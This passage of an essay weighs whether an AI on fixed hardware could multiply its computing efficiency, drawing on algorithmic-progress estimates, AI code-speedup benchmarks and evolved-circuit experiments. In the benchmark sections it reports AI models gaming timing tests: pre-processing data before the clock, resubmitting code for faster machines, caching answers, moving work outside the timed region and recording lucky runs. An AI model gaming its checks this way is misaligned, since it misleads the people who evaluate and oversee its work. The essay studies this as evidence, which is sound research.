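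Later estimates are mostly higher and much less certain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares them in an essay on software progress. They include estimates from a 2025 paper by Ho and other researchers, a paper by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and an analysis by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last column of the table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take at each rate.

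| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years to a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 | 6.3 |
| Ho and others, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 3.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.3 |

The range in the first row is wider than the original because it comes from later data. Scher's figure of 20 is an overall judgement, and the median of his measurements was 16.

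The disagreement is partly due to method. Scher chose a level of ability and tracked how much less computation later models needed to reach it. This measures how little computation developers need to catch up with an existing result, and it often rests on a handful of models, so chance can produce absurd figures. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 244 million a year.

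Catching up can also be easier than leading. In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger model's ability and took 3% of the computation to train, but the 3% excludes the training of the larger model. Distillation reduces the computation needed to match an existing level of ability, but it doesn't let anyone reach a new level with the same computation. Several of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

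The weakness of the statistical approach is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most computation also have the best methods, the formula can misattribute the effects of one to the other. Whitfill argues that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of some estimates. None of the figures fully covers post-training, because companies publish too little about the computation they use for it.

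A direct comparison of two models supports an efficiency gain of at least a few-fold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that algorithms became two to five times more efficient each year.

A saving in training computation allows a proportionally smaller increase in the number of copies of an AI. A better training method does not reduce the computation needed to run an existing model, so the AI would have to train a successor. If the successor has the same ability, and the model and its training text shrink by the same factor, a tenfold saving in training makes the model only about 3.2 times smaller, because training computation depends on the product of the two. A thousandfold saving would allow roughly 32 times as many copies. The AI could instead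 use the saving to train a more capable model.

### How much of the gain is better data

"Algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer, because most estimates include the effect of better training text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better text accounts for most of the total. Developers once trained models on almost unfiltered web pages, but now they filter heavily and add text written by other models. Millidge also sees signs that changes to the algorithms themselves, including new forms of attention and a new way of adjusting parameters during training, are becoming more important again.

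*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested how much of the gain came from better training recipes and how much from better text. It took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave the same test results as the oldest with a twelfth of the computation, while the newest recipe reduced computation by a factor of only 3.7. Multiplying these gives a factor of 44, but combining the newest recipe with the newest text reduced computation by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years.

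That is well below Ho's threefold gain a year, which would compound to about 700-fold over six years. Patel and Han point out that their models were too small to show some improvements, and that many recipe changes mainly help keep the training of large models from breaking down. They also tested only one set of fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

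Better data can still count as overhang. Filtering text a company already has needs no new chips, and an AI could test one filter after another. But the gains from filtering the same web pages are limited, and an AI on a closed machine could not buy new text from human experts unnoticed. It is unclear how much a model can gain from text it writes itself, and the experiment did not test this.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train, with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to code that uses the chips better. This split is a rough guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience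 of training such models. If the split is about right, the improvements other than cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 100, or slightly less than a factor of two each year.

### Advances that pay off only at large scale

The most important change in language models since 2012 was the move from LSTMs to Transformers, the architecture that nearly all current language models use. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer uses attention to relate the tokens to one another directly.

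In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace where the gains since 2012 came from. Ho's estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate results would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold.

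They explain most of the difference by scale. When they trained larger models, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. This happens when the avoidable part of the loss falls faster for one design than for the other. If it falls in proportion to *C*^−a for LSTMs and *C*^−b for Transformers, where *C* is training computation and *b* is larger than *a*, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

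*C*^(b/a − 1).

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage grew by 63% a year while the computation used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplied the advantage by about 2.2.

The trend, extended to the training budgets of 2023 (about 10²² FLOP), gives a total gain of roughly 3,360 times. The move to early Transformers provides a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" correction of 2022, which was to train on more text for each parameter, provides another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

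Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes the trend holds over about five further orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might fall behind more slowly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the totals shifted, but the two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

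*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) similarly reports that three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times on a model with 165 million parameters. Advances that depended on scale, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives, gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large models. Josephson's team classified many of these advances from the literature rather than testing them at several sizes.

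If hardware stops growing, an advance of this kind that developers already use stops producing gains. Suppose developers train a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, which sends each token through only part of the network. These models seem to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size, so by that comparison they don't improve from year to year. An AI that could not add chips would lose this part of the trend, so the yearly rates in the table would overstate what it could achieve.

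A new advance would be different, because the fixed hardware may already be very large. An AI running on 100,000 GPUs would have the scale at which something like the Transformer helps most, and could get the full benefit as soon as it had trained a new model. The same advance would help less on a smaller machine, though still a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues put the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at a factor of about 77 for the training budgets of 2017. The overhang therefore depends on both the size of the machine and the inefficiency of its software, and is probably greatest in the largest data centres.

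The AI would still have to recognise such an advance, which may look useless in a small test. Large tests use computation that the AI needs for other work. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs.

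Limited hardware has not stopped progress so far. Under export controls on advanced chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But according to Josephson, DeepSeek's most useful improvements work best at scale. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, an AI on fixed hardware could keep improving its successors as long as it could find or make better training data.

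## What AI systems have gained on fixed hardware so far

People made almost all of the improvements described so far. The argument's third premise is that an AI could find such improvements by itself. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by asking AI models to make a program run faster on a fixed machine.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled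 human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

In the system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is the technical report that accompanies a release), Anthropic gives scores for two models in between. It also reports a second test, in which the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or other accelerator chip.

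| Model | Date | Training code (average speedup) | Kernel (best speedup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34 | 190 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.9 | 399 |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, and they depend heavily on how slow the starting code was. The company warns against reading them as speedups for real training. Its system card for Opus 4.6 describes the starting code as a program that trains a small language model using only a CPU. Companies train their large models on accelerators, with code that engineers have tuned for years. If the starting code uses the CPU poorly, a 52-fold speedup doesn't require new ideas. Using all 18 cores and adding vector instructions was enough to make Leiserson's matrix program about 60 times as fast.

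The comparison with a human is also limited, because Anthropic estimates how long a person would need to reach a factor of 4, not how far that person would get in a week. For the kernel test, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about an hour to reach a factor of 4, eight hours to reach 200 and forty hours to reach 300. By those estimates, an expert could reach half of Mythos Preview's best score in one working day and three-quarters of it in a week. This supports the idea that cheap programming labour would make neglected work worth doing, but it isn't evidence that the model finds gains that people can't.

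The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code. The average rose from 3 to 52 in eleven months, which means the models have become much better at this kind of work.

The programs around a model also affect its results. Opus 4.6 reached a factor of 190 on the kernel test with Anthropic's usual scaffold and 427 with an experimental one. Anthropic calls this a sign of "capability overhang", another use of "overhang" that refers to ability a model already has but its tools don't bring out.

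### The NanoGPT speedrun

Speeding up code that many people have already tuned is a harder test. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each entry trains on a public collection of web text until the model's loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. Contestants may change the model's architecture, the code and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training). The contest started in May 2024 from the design of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

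In April 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis of the contest's first 77 records. The training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in less than two years, a factor of 31. Most of the early records came from changes to the architecture. Later ones came from improvements to attention and to how the GPUs share the work, and improvements to the optimiser and the kernels have recently become more common.

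Much of this progress came from catching up with existing research. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas taken directly from papers and libraries, 3.0 to adapted ideas and 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Multiplied together, these give roughly the total. One entry gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released attention library. But the contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that the developers of some much larger models later adopted.

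METR also cites an estimate by Whitfill that better software has made this training 707 times as fast on the same hardware since the original GPT-2 of 2019. The estimate covers about seven years and applies only to a very small model.

AI systems contributed little of the speedup. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it run code and experiments on its own), and each of the four also credits a human. METR judged the agents' ideas shallow or moderate, though one agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. A second METR study, from July (METR, 2026), found that no record after the nineteenth had cut the time by more than 8%. All four AI records came after the nineteenth, so together they contributed a factor of 1.4 at most. They are hard to interpret because nobody has disclosed how many attempts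 failed, how much computation the agents used or how closely people guided them.

In the same study, METR tested agents directly. The agents started from a March 2026 record, which took 85.56 seconds, and had access to 32 H100s. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 over five days, covering both the model and the GPUs. METR repeated the measurements to rule out luck and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models had gained nothing. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, rejecting some changes as too closely fitted to the exact target. One such change kept training past the planned end until the loss reached 3.28.

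Opus 4.6 made Anthropic's slow code 34 times as fast, but Opus 4.8, a later model, would need 47 runs as productive as this one to double the speed of tuned code. METR estimates, very roughly, that human contestants need 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, at a cost of about $2,500, so $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%. The agents were at some disadvantage because earlier agents had already contributed to the starting code. METR also considers its setup wasteful, since experiments took up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a cheaper setup would have led to larger gains.

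Stronger models have since done better in a related contest, the speedrun's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents based on 18 models, without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. In nearly nine days on eight H200 GPUs, Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17% to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human claim. It made half of that progress in the first 24 hours. If each step still took the same time, which the contest doesn't measure, training would be about 1.2 times as fast.

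None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models came up with the same good ideas, and the best models did better mainly because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated experiments that had borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed changes that had stopped helping. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone, and some of the pairs helped.

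This kind of persistent search uses a lot of computation. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time. An AI confined to its own machine would have to take those GPU-hours from its other work.

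### The CIFAR speedrun

In a similar contest, entrants train a network as quickly as possible on a single A100 GPU to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, with 94% accuracy. In a 2026 test, three models each had five attempts at the record of 1.98 seconds, with 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not beat it. Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds.

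Fable 5's idea was mostly to start with smaller pictures. The originals are 32 pixels wide, but it began training on versions 24 pixels wide, moved up to 28, and then used the full size for the rest of the run. Small pictures contain less information, so the network needed slightly more training, but the early steps were so much faster that the total time fell. Contestants who work with larger pictures have long used this technique, but none of the published CIFAR entries did. Opus 4.8 also thought of it in one attempt, but wrongly assumed that existing programs already used it and never tried it.

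The scores recorded during Fable 5's attempts showed a 22% improvement, but part of that came from gaming the test. Fable 5 prepared the training images before the clock started, which would have given a time of 1.766 seconds if the testers had accepted it. It also kept submitting equivalent code, hoping to land on a faster rented machine. In its best attempt, it let the GPU cool for 60 seconds before each timed run, which saved about nine milliseconds. It often used these tricks after it had declared its work finished and the test program had told it to keep going. The testers had to remove the tricks and run the program 200 times to find the real gain.

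### Kernels written by AI

Kernels do most of the heavy arithmetic in AI, and leading experts can spend weeks or months tuning one for a new chip. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of that expertise a model still needs by giving a general-purpose coding agent little more than a goal. The agent was asked to write a kernel for a named operation that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one on an NVIDIA B200 GPU, without looking at the existing code. It mostly ran on Claude Fable 5.1 and had to build its own tests. Chen and colleagues then checked and timed every kernel themselves.

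The agent's kernels were faster than human-maintained libraries on 8 of 10 operations, by average factors of 1.14 to 2.34, and about as fast on a ninth. On the tenth, the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, the agent's kernel reached only 77% of the library's speed. FlashAttention-4 is the latest in a series of attention kernels that experts have redesigned for successive generations of chips. But AVO, a specialised agent from NVIDIA, beat the same FlashAttention kernel by 18%, so AI systems can improve even very well-tuned code.

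Some of the agent's advantage over the libraries may come from specialisation, since in this comparison it wrote a separate kernel for each input size, while a library has to handle many sizes. Chen and colleagues found that specialised tools and instructions gave the agent no overall benefit when it optimised for a single size, but helped when one solution had to cover every size in a test set.

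Results on KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks, are also modest. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists systems with average speedups of about 1.2 to 2.7 times over the ordinary mode of PyTorch, a common software library for AI, which is easier to beat than an expert's kernel. Human help also still seems to improve results. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites a report on a kernel-writing contest in which agents with human help beat fully autonomous agents on every kernel, although the report does not isolate what the people contributed.

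Several much larger speedups have turned out to be false. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000, because the kernel could save its answers on the first call and return them on every later one while still passing the correctness checks. Chen and colleagues mention another kernel, with an apparent speedup of 374, that returned its input whenever it recognised the shape of the test data. In Anthropic's training-code test, Mythos Preview moved the calculation into a function that ran outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores in the table.

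Even code that doesn't cheat can produce a false record if the model runs it often enough. After one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code. It noted a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as its new best.

An AI that cheated on its own tests would not become faster and would waste computation on useless changes. Strict tests can prevent much of this. In Prime Intellect's larger experiment, each claimed record had to pass eight training runs with settings the agent could not alter, and a separate AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports. But people wrote those rules after seeing earlier agents abuse looser ones. An AI improving itself without people would have to design equally strict tests for its own work.

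### From a faster part to a faster system

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a program that uses it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a good example. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A programmer supplies a working program, some instructions and an evaluator, which is a program that scores new versions.
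2. Language models propose changes to programs from a database.
3. The evaluator tests and scores the new versions.
4. The best correct versions go into the database, where they become starting points for further changes. The system also keeps some variety among them, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training its Gemini models. The kernel that performs this multiplication became 23% faster, but total training time fell by only 1%, which would be consistent with the kernel accounting for about 5% of training time.

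Amdahl's law gives the general relationship. If a part that takes a share *p* of the running time becomes *s* times as fast, then

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

If an AI makes the code that takes up 60% of a program's running time 52 times as fast, that part shrinks to about 1.2% of the original time (0.6 ÷ 52). The other 40% is unchanged, so the program takes 41.2% of its original time and runs only about 2.4 times as fast. Even if the improved part took no time, the program would run only 2.5 times as fast. A kernel that becomes 2.34 times as fast, the best average in the comparison with human libraries, would speed up a program by only 13% if it originally took a fifth of the running time.

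For a thousandfold gain, an AI would have to speed up code that accounts for at least 99.9% of the original running time. This is possible because it can work on one part after another. In the example, the untouched 40% now takes up 97% of the remaining time, so it is the obvious next target. If the AI made that part ten times as fast, the total gain would rise from 2.4 to about 19. But some of the remaining time may be spent reading memory or sending data between chips, which new code can only partly reduce.

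The speedruns and Anthropic's test already account for this effect within the training program, because they measure a whole training run or the steps it needs. But the training program is only part of what an AI would have to improve. A faster one doesn't speed up an existing model's output or the collection of data. Anthropic has seen the same pattern in its own work, where engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

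### Whether the gains carry over to large models

The speedrun model has 124 million parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Some improvements, such as Muon, work at both sizes. Others probably don't, and the agents' changes in METR's test seem unlikely to. The maintainer said these changes mostly adjusted settings, and thought they would be less useful for other models than the changes people usually make.

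Conversely, a small test can miss methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Results from small contests could therefore understate what an AI would find on a large machine, provided the AI could run the experiments needed.

Anthropic reports giving a team of Claude agents an open research problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scoring them on how much of a performance gap they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation, but their result did not transfer cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic offers to customers. Although this research problem was unrelated to speed, an AI looking for better training methods would face the same difficulty, since it would also have to do most of its experiments on small models.

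AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is small, but it is useful because it comes from the training of a leading company's own models. It is worth having on an expensive training run, though it is nowhere near an order of magnitude. The result dates from 2025 and covers one kernel, and the models available now are much better programmers.

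## What a circuit can do beyond what its designers ask of it

All the gains described so far came from changing programs while the chip's circuit stayed the same. But a circuit can physically do much more than its programs use, because engineers design chips by rules that exclude most of the circuit's possible behaviour. If a circuit could do many times more useful computation without those rules, an AI that could get around them might gain more than the limits on utilisation suggest.

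A transistor, for example, is an amplifier whose output varies continuously with its input, but the designer of a digital chip treats it as a switch that is either on or off. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, point out that this simplification works only if the designer also prevents whatever it ignores, such as the voltages in between, from affecting the result. Each simplification therefore restricts which circuits engineers can build.

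### What the design rules buy and what they cost

Digital circuits use two voltage levels, which stand for 0 and 1. A gate, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards the nearer level, so small errors don't build up over billions of steps. An analogue circuit can add two numbers by joining two wires, because the currents add up, while a simple digital circuit needs about 40 gates to add two eight-bit numbers. But the digital sum is exact, and noise of 1% in the analogue current would shift the answer by two or three of the 256 values that eight bits can represent. Gordon and Bentley note in *On Evolvable Hardware* that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation, but that people can design far more complex circuits by digital rules.

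Most digital chips also have a common clock, a signal that sets when every part moves to the next step. A gate's output may be wrong until it settles, so the rest of the circuit waits for the next tick before using it. This makes the timing predictable, but every step takes as long as the slowest one. Suppose a calculation has three steps, which need 0.4, 0.6 and 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The clock can tick only once per nanosecond, so the calculation takes 3 nanoseconds instead of 2.

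Manufacturers slow the clock further to leave a safety margin. Heat and ageing change the speed of transistors, and no two chips are quite alike, but customers expect every chip to work at the advertised speed. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same oscillator, a circuit that switches back and forth as fast as its parts allow, onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so the fastest chip was about 6% faster than the slowest. A design that has to work on all four must allow for the slowest. If heat and ageing brought the total margin to 20%, the calculation in the example would take 3.6 nanoseconds, or 1.8 times as long as its steps need.

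Engineers divide a chip into modules, such as a multiplier or a block of memory, and strictly limit how these can affect one another. They can then design and test each module separately and reuse it in the next chip. But they give up any useful interaction between neighbouring parts. A module built for general use may also contain circuitry that a particular job doesn't need.

Processors also have a fixed instruction set, the list of operations that a program can use. This allows the same program to run on many different chips, and a manufacturer can redesign the circuit without breaking old software. But the processor has to fetch and decode each instruction, and a program must build any operation not on the list from several others. For example, a processor with no instruction for reversing the order of 64 bits may need 20 or more instructions to do it, while a purpose-built circuit only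 needs crossed wires.

The total effect of these rules in limiting circuits is hard to measure, because that would require a comparable circuit that ignores them. Engineers have no practical way to design one, since they would have to solve equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once.

### Thompson's experiment

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex avoided this difficulty by letting a computer find a circuit through trial and error. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment, which he presented in 1996.

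The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a 64-by-64 grid of cells. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of it. For each cell, 18 bits set a simple logic function and the connections to the four neighbouring cells, so a string of 1,800 bits described a complete circuit. None of the about 10⁵⁴² possible strings could damage the chip, so the computer could try any of them.

The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kHz (1,000 waves a second) from one of 10 kHz. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. With a clock, the circuit could easily do this by counting the ticks in each wave, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. One wave of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, while each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, at least 200,000 times faster. Many people thought the task was impossible.

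Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. A desktop PC generated 50 random strings and loaded them onto the chip one at a time. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score depended on how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Small improvements had to raise the score, and earlier experiments had failed because they recorded only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The PC made the other 49 from earlier strings, favouring those with high scores. It often combined two strings, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new one.

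No circuit in the first generation could do the task, and the best one gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100 it held the output almost steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. Later generations instead produced irregular waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were now working as amplifiers connected in loops instead of as logic gates. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last rare errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

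Thompson stopped the experiment at generation 5,000. Its 250,000 five-second tests add up to about 14 days, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. It ran unattended while he worked on another project.

To see which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but fixing another badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Engineers divide chips into modules partly to prevent such effects.

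### How far the circuit depended on its surroundings

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred during the experiment, but less reliably outside it. When a 60-watt light bulb heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When Thompson opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no measure of time except the physical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature.

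Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7% lower there, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect. A further 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. The first circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later spent months trying to find out how it worked. The circuit responds to how long its input stays high. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit settles and all detectable activity stops. The input can then stay high for up to half a millisecond. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of it dropping, the output becomes correct for the length of time the input was high. Something on the chip must therefore change during the wait, but their measurements did not reveal what. They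 guessed that a stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge, might slowly fill or empty. A digital simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, as did a copy built from separate chips. The apparently unconnected cells lie on or next to the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and seem to make fine adjustments to the delays.

Thompson hoped to get more reliable circuits by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) addressed reliability. Gordon and Bentley describe a follow-up in which Thompson and Layzell tested circuits under a range of conditions and supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation matched its behaviour exactly.

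When circuits had to work in varied conditions and a clock was available, the search produced one that obeyed digital rules, although nothing required it to. This suggests that the rules are partly good engineering, but the experiment changed two things at once, so it is unclear which one mattered. The simulation also showed many brief stray signals, which Thompson took as a hint that such a search can find digital circuits a human designer wouldn't consider.

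Twenty years later, Whitley and colleagues found the same fragility in modern FPGAs. They evolved an oscillator that reached its target frequency but drifted by as much as 100 Hz. On two other chips of the same model, the circuit produced no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After the chip was refrigerated at 7 °C, it had to warm up for several minutes before the circuit worked again.

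### From a tone detector to an AI model

Thompson's experiment shows that useful behaviour exists outside the normal design rules, but it doesn't show how much a large computation could gain from that behaviour. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) hypothesizes that conventional methods never consider most possible circuits. Even if this is true, we can't infer from the number of unexplored circuits how much better the best of them would be.

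The tone detector experiment gives no ratio either, because it did not include a human design for the same task on the same chip. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, but conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

The circuit saved space rather than time. Filling the chip with copies could turn that space into more computation, but each copy would need adjusting to its own position. The XC6216 has room for 36 separate 10-by-10 regions. If each new region took seven hours of further evolution, filling the chip would take about ten days. Even then, a rise in temperature might disrupt the circuits, and the copies might interfere with one another.

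An AI model is far larger than a tone detector and passes each result through many further steps, so errors can accumulate. But it still works well with its parameters rounded to four bits, so it might also tolerate some analogue noise. Engineers have tried to exploit this kind of physics deliberately. Thompson and colleagues cite Carver Mead's analogue chips, including a "silicon retina", which perform neural computations with continuously varying voltages. Mead designed these chips by hand, so evolution is not the only way to use more of a circuit's behaviour. An AI could use such a chip only if it were already installed.

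### Why evolved hardware did not spread

Researchers call this approach evolvable hardware. Its early supporters hoped to evolve complex circuits that would beat conventional designs, but the approach did not scale. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Evolvable Hardware and Industry Using Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Vasicek, 2018), the most complex digital circuits that researchers evolved directly from gates in the first two decades had tens of gates and around 20 inputs, while industrial circuits had thousands of gates or more. A circuit that multiplies five-bit numbers needs roughly twice as many gates as one that multiplies four-bit numbers, but evolving it took more than 170 times as many trials. Each trial also took about four times as long, so the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 700.

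The time per trial grows because a circuit with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations of input values. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs, for which testing every combination once would take about 38 billion years at a million combinations a second. Testing only a sample is risky. In one set of experiments, researchers tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier from part of the table of correct answers, and never got a circuit that worked for the rest.

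Analogue circuits were a partial exception. Vasicek mentions that John Koza, a pioneer of evolving computer programs, obtained tens of analogue circuits that could compete with human designs. A small change to an analogue circuit often changes its output only a little, which may make it easier for a search to improve the circuit step by step.

The supply of suitable chips was another problem. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did in the XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip, but then discontinued the series. Manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret, partly for security, so researchers could no longer alter circuits at this level. Whitley and colleagues blame this for halting experiments like Thompson's until other engineers worked out the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it in 2015. The lack of suitable chips cannot be the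 whole explanation, because researchers who evolved digital circuits in simulation didn't need the XC6200 and still got stuck at small sizes.

Evolved circuits are also hard to check. Layzell (1998) observes in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment can reach only a small part of an FPGA. A company would hesitate to sell a product that it couldn't explain and that might fail in hot weather.

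Engineers did find uses for the method in tuning circuits that already worked. *Evolving Hardware*, by Gordon and Bentley, reports that manufacturers used it to correct mobile phone filters, whose components vary slightly from one unit to the next. In another project, a genetic algorithm adjusted signal timing after manufacture, and simulations suggested that the share of usable chips could rise by almost 50%. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes a plan to let spacecraft electronics reconfigure themselves when extreme temperatures change how their parts behave.

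Evolution has also improved large digital circuits when it started from a correct design. Vasicek tested this on 100 real circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates. The program used formal verification, a mathematical check that two circuits always give the same output, instead of trying every input. On average, the program removed 34% of the gates in 15 minutes. If area fell by the same share, the same silicon could hold about 1.5 times as many copies of the circuit. This test is a better guide to large computations than the tone detector, though it measures only gate count and the resulting circuits still work within digital rules.

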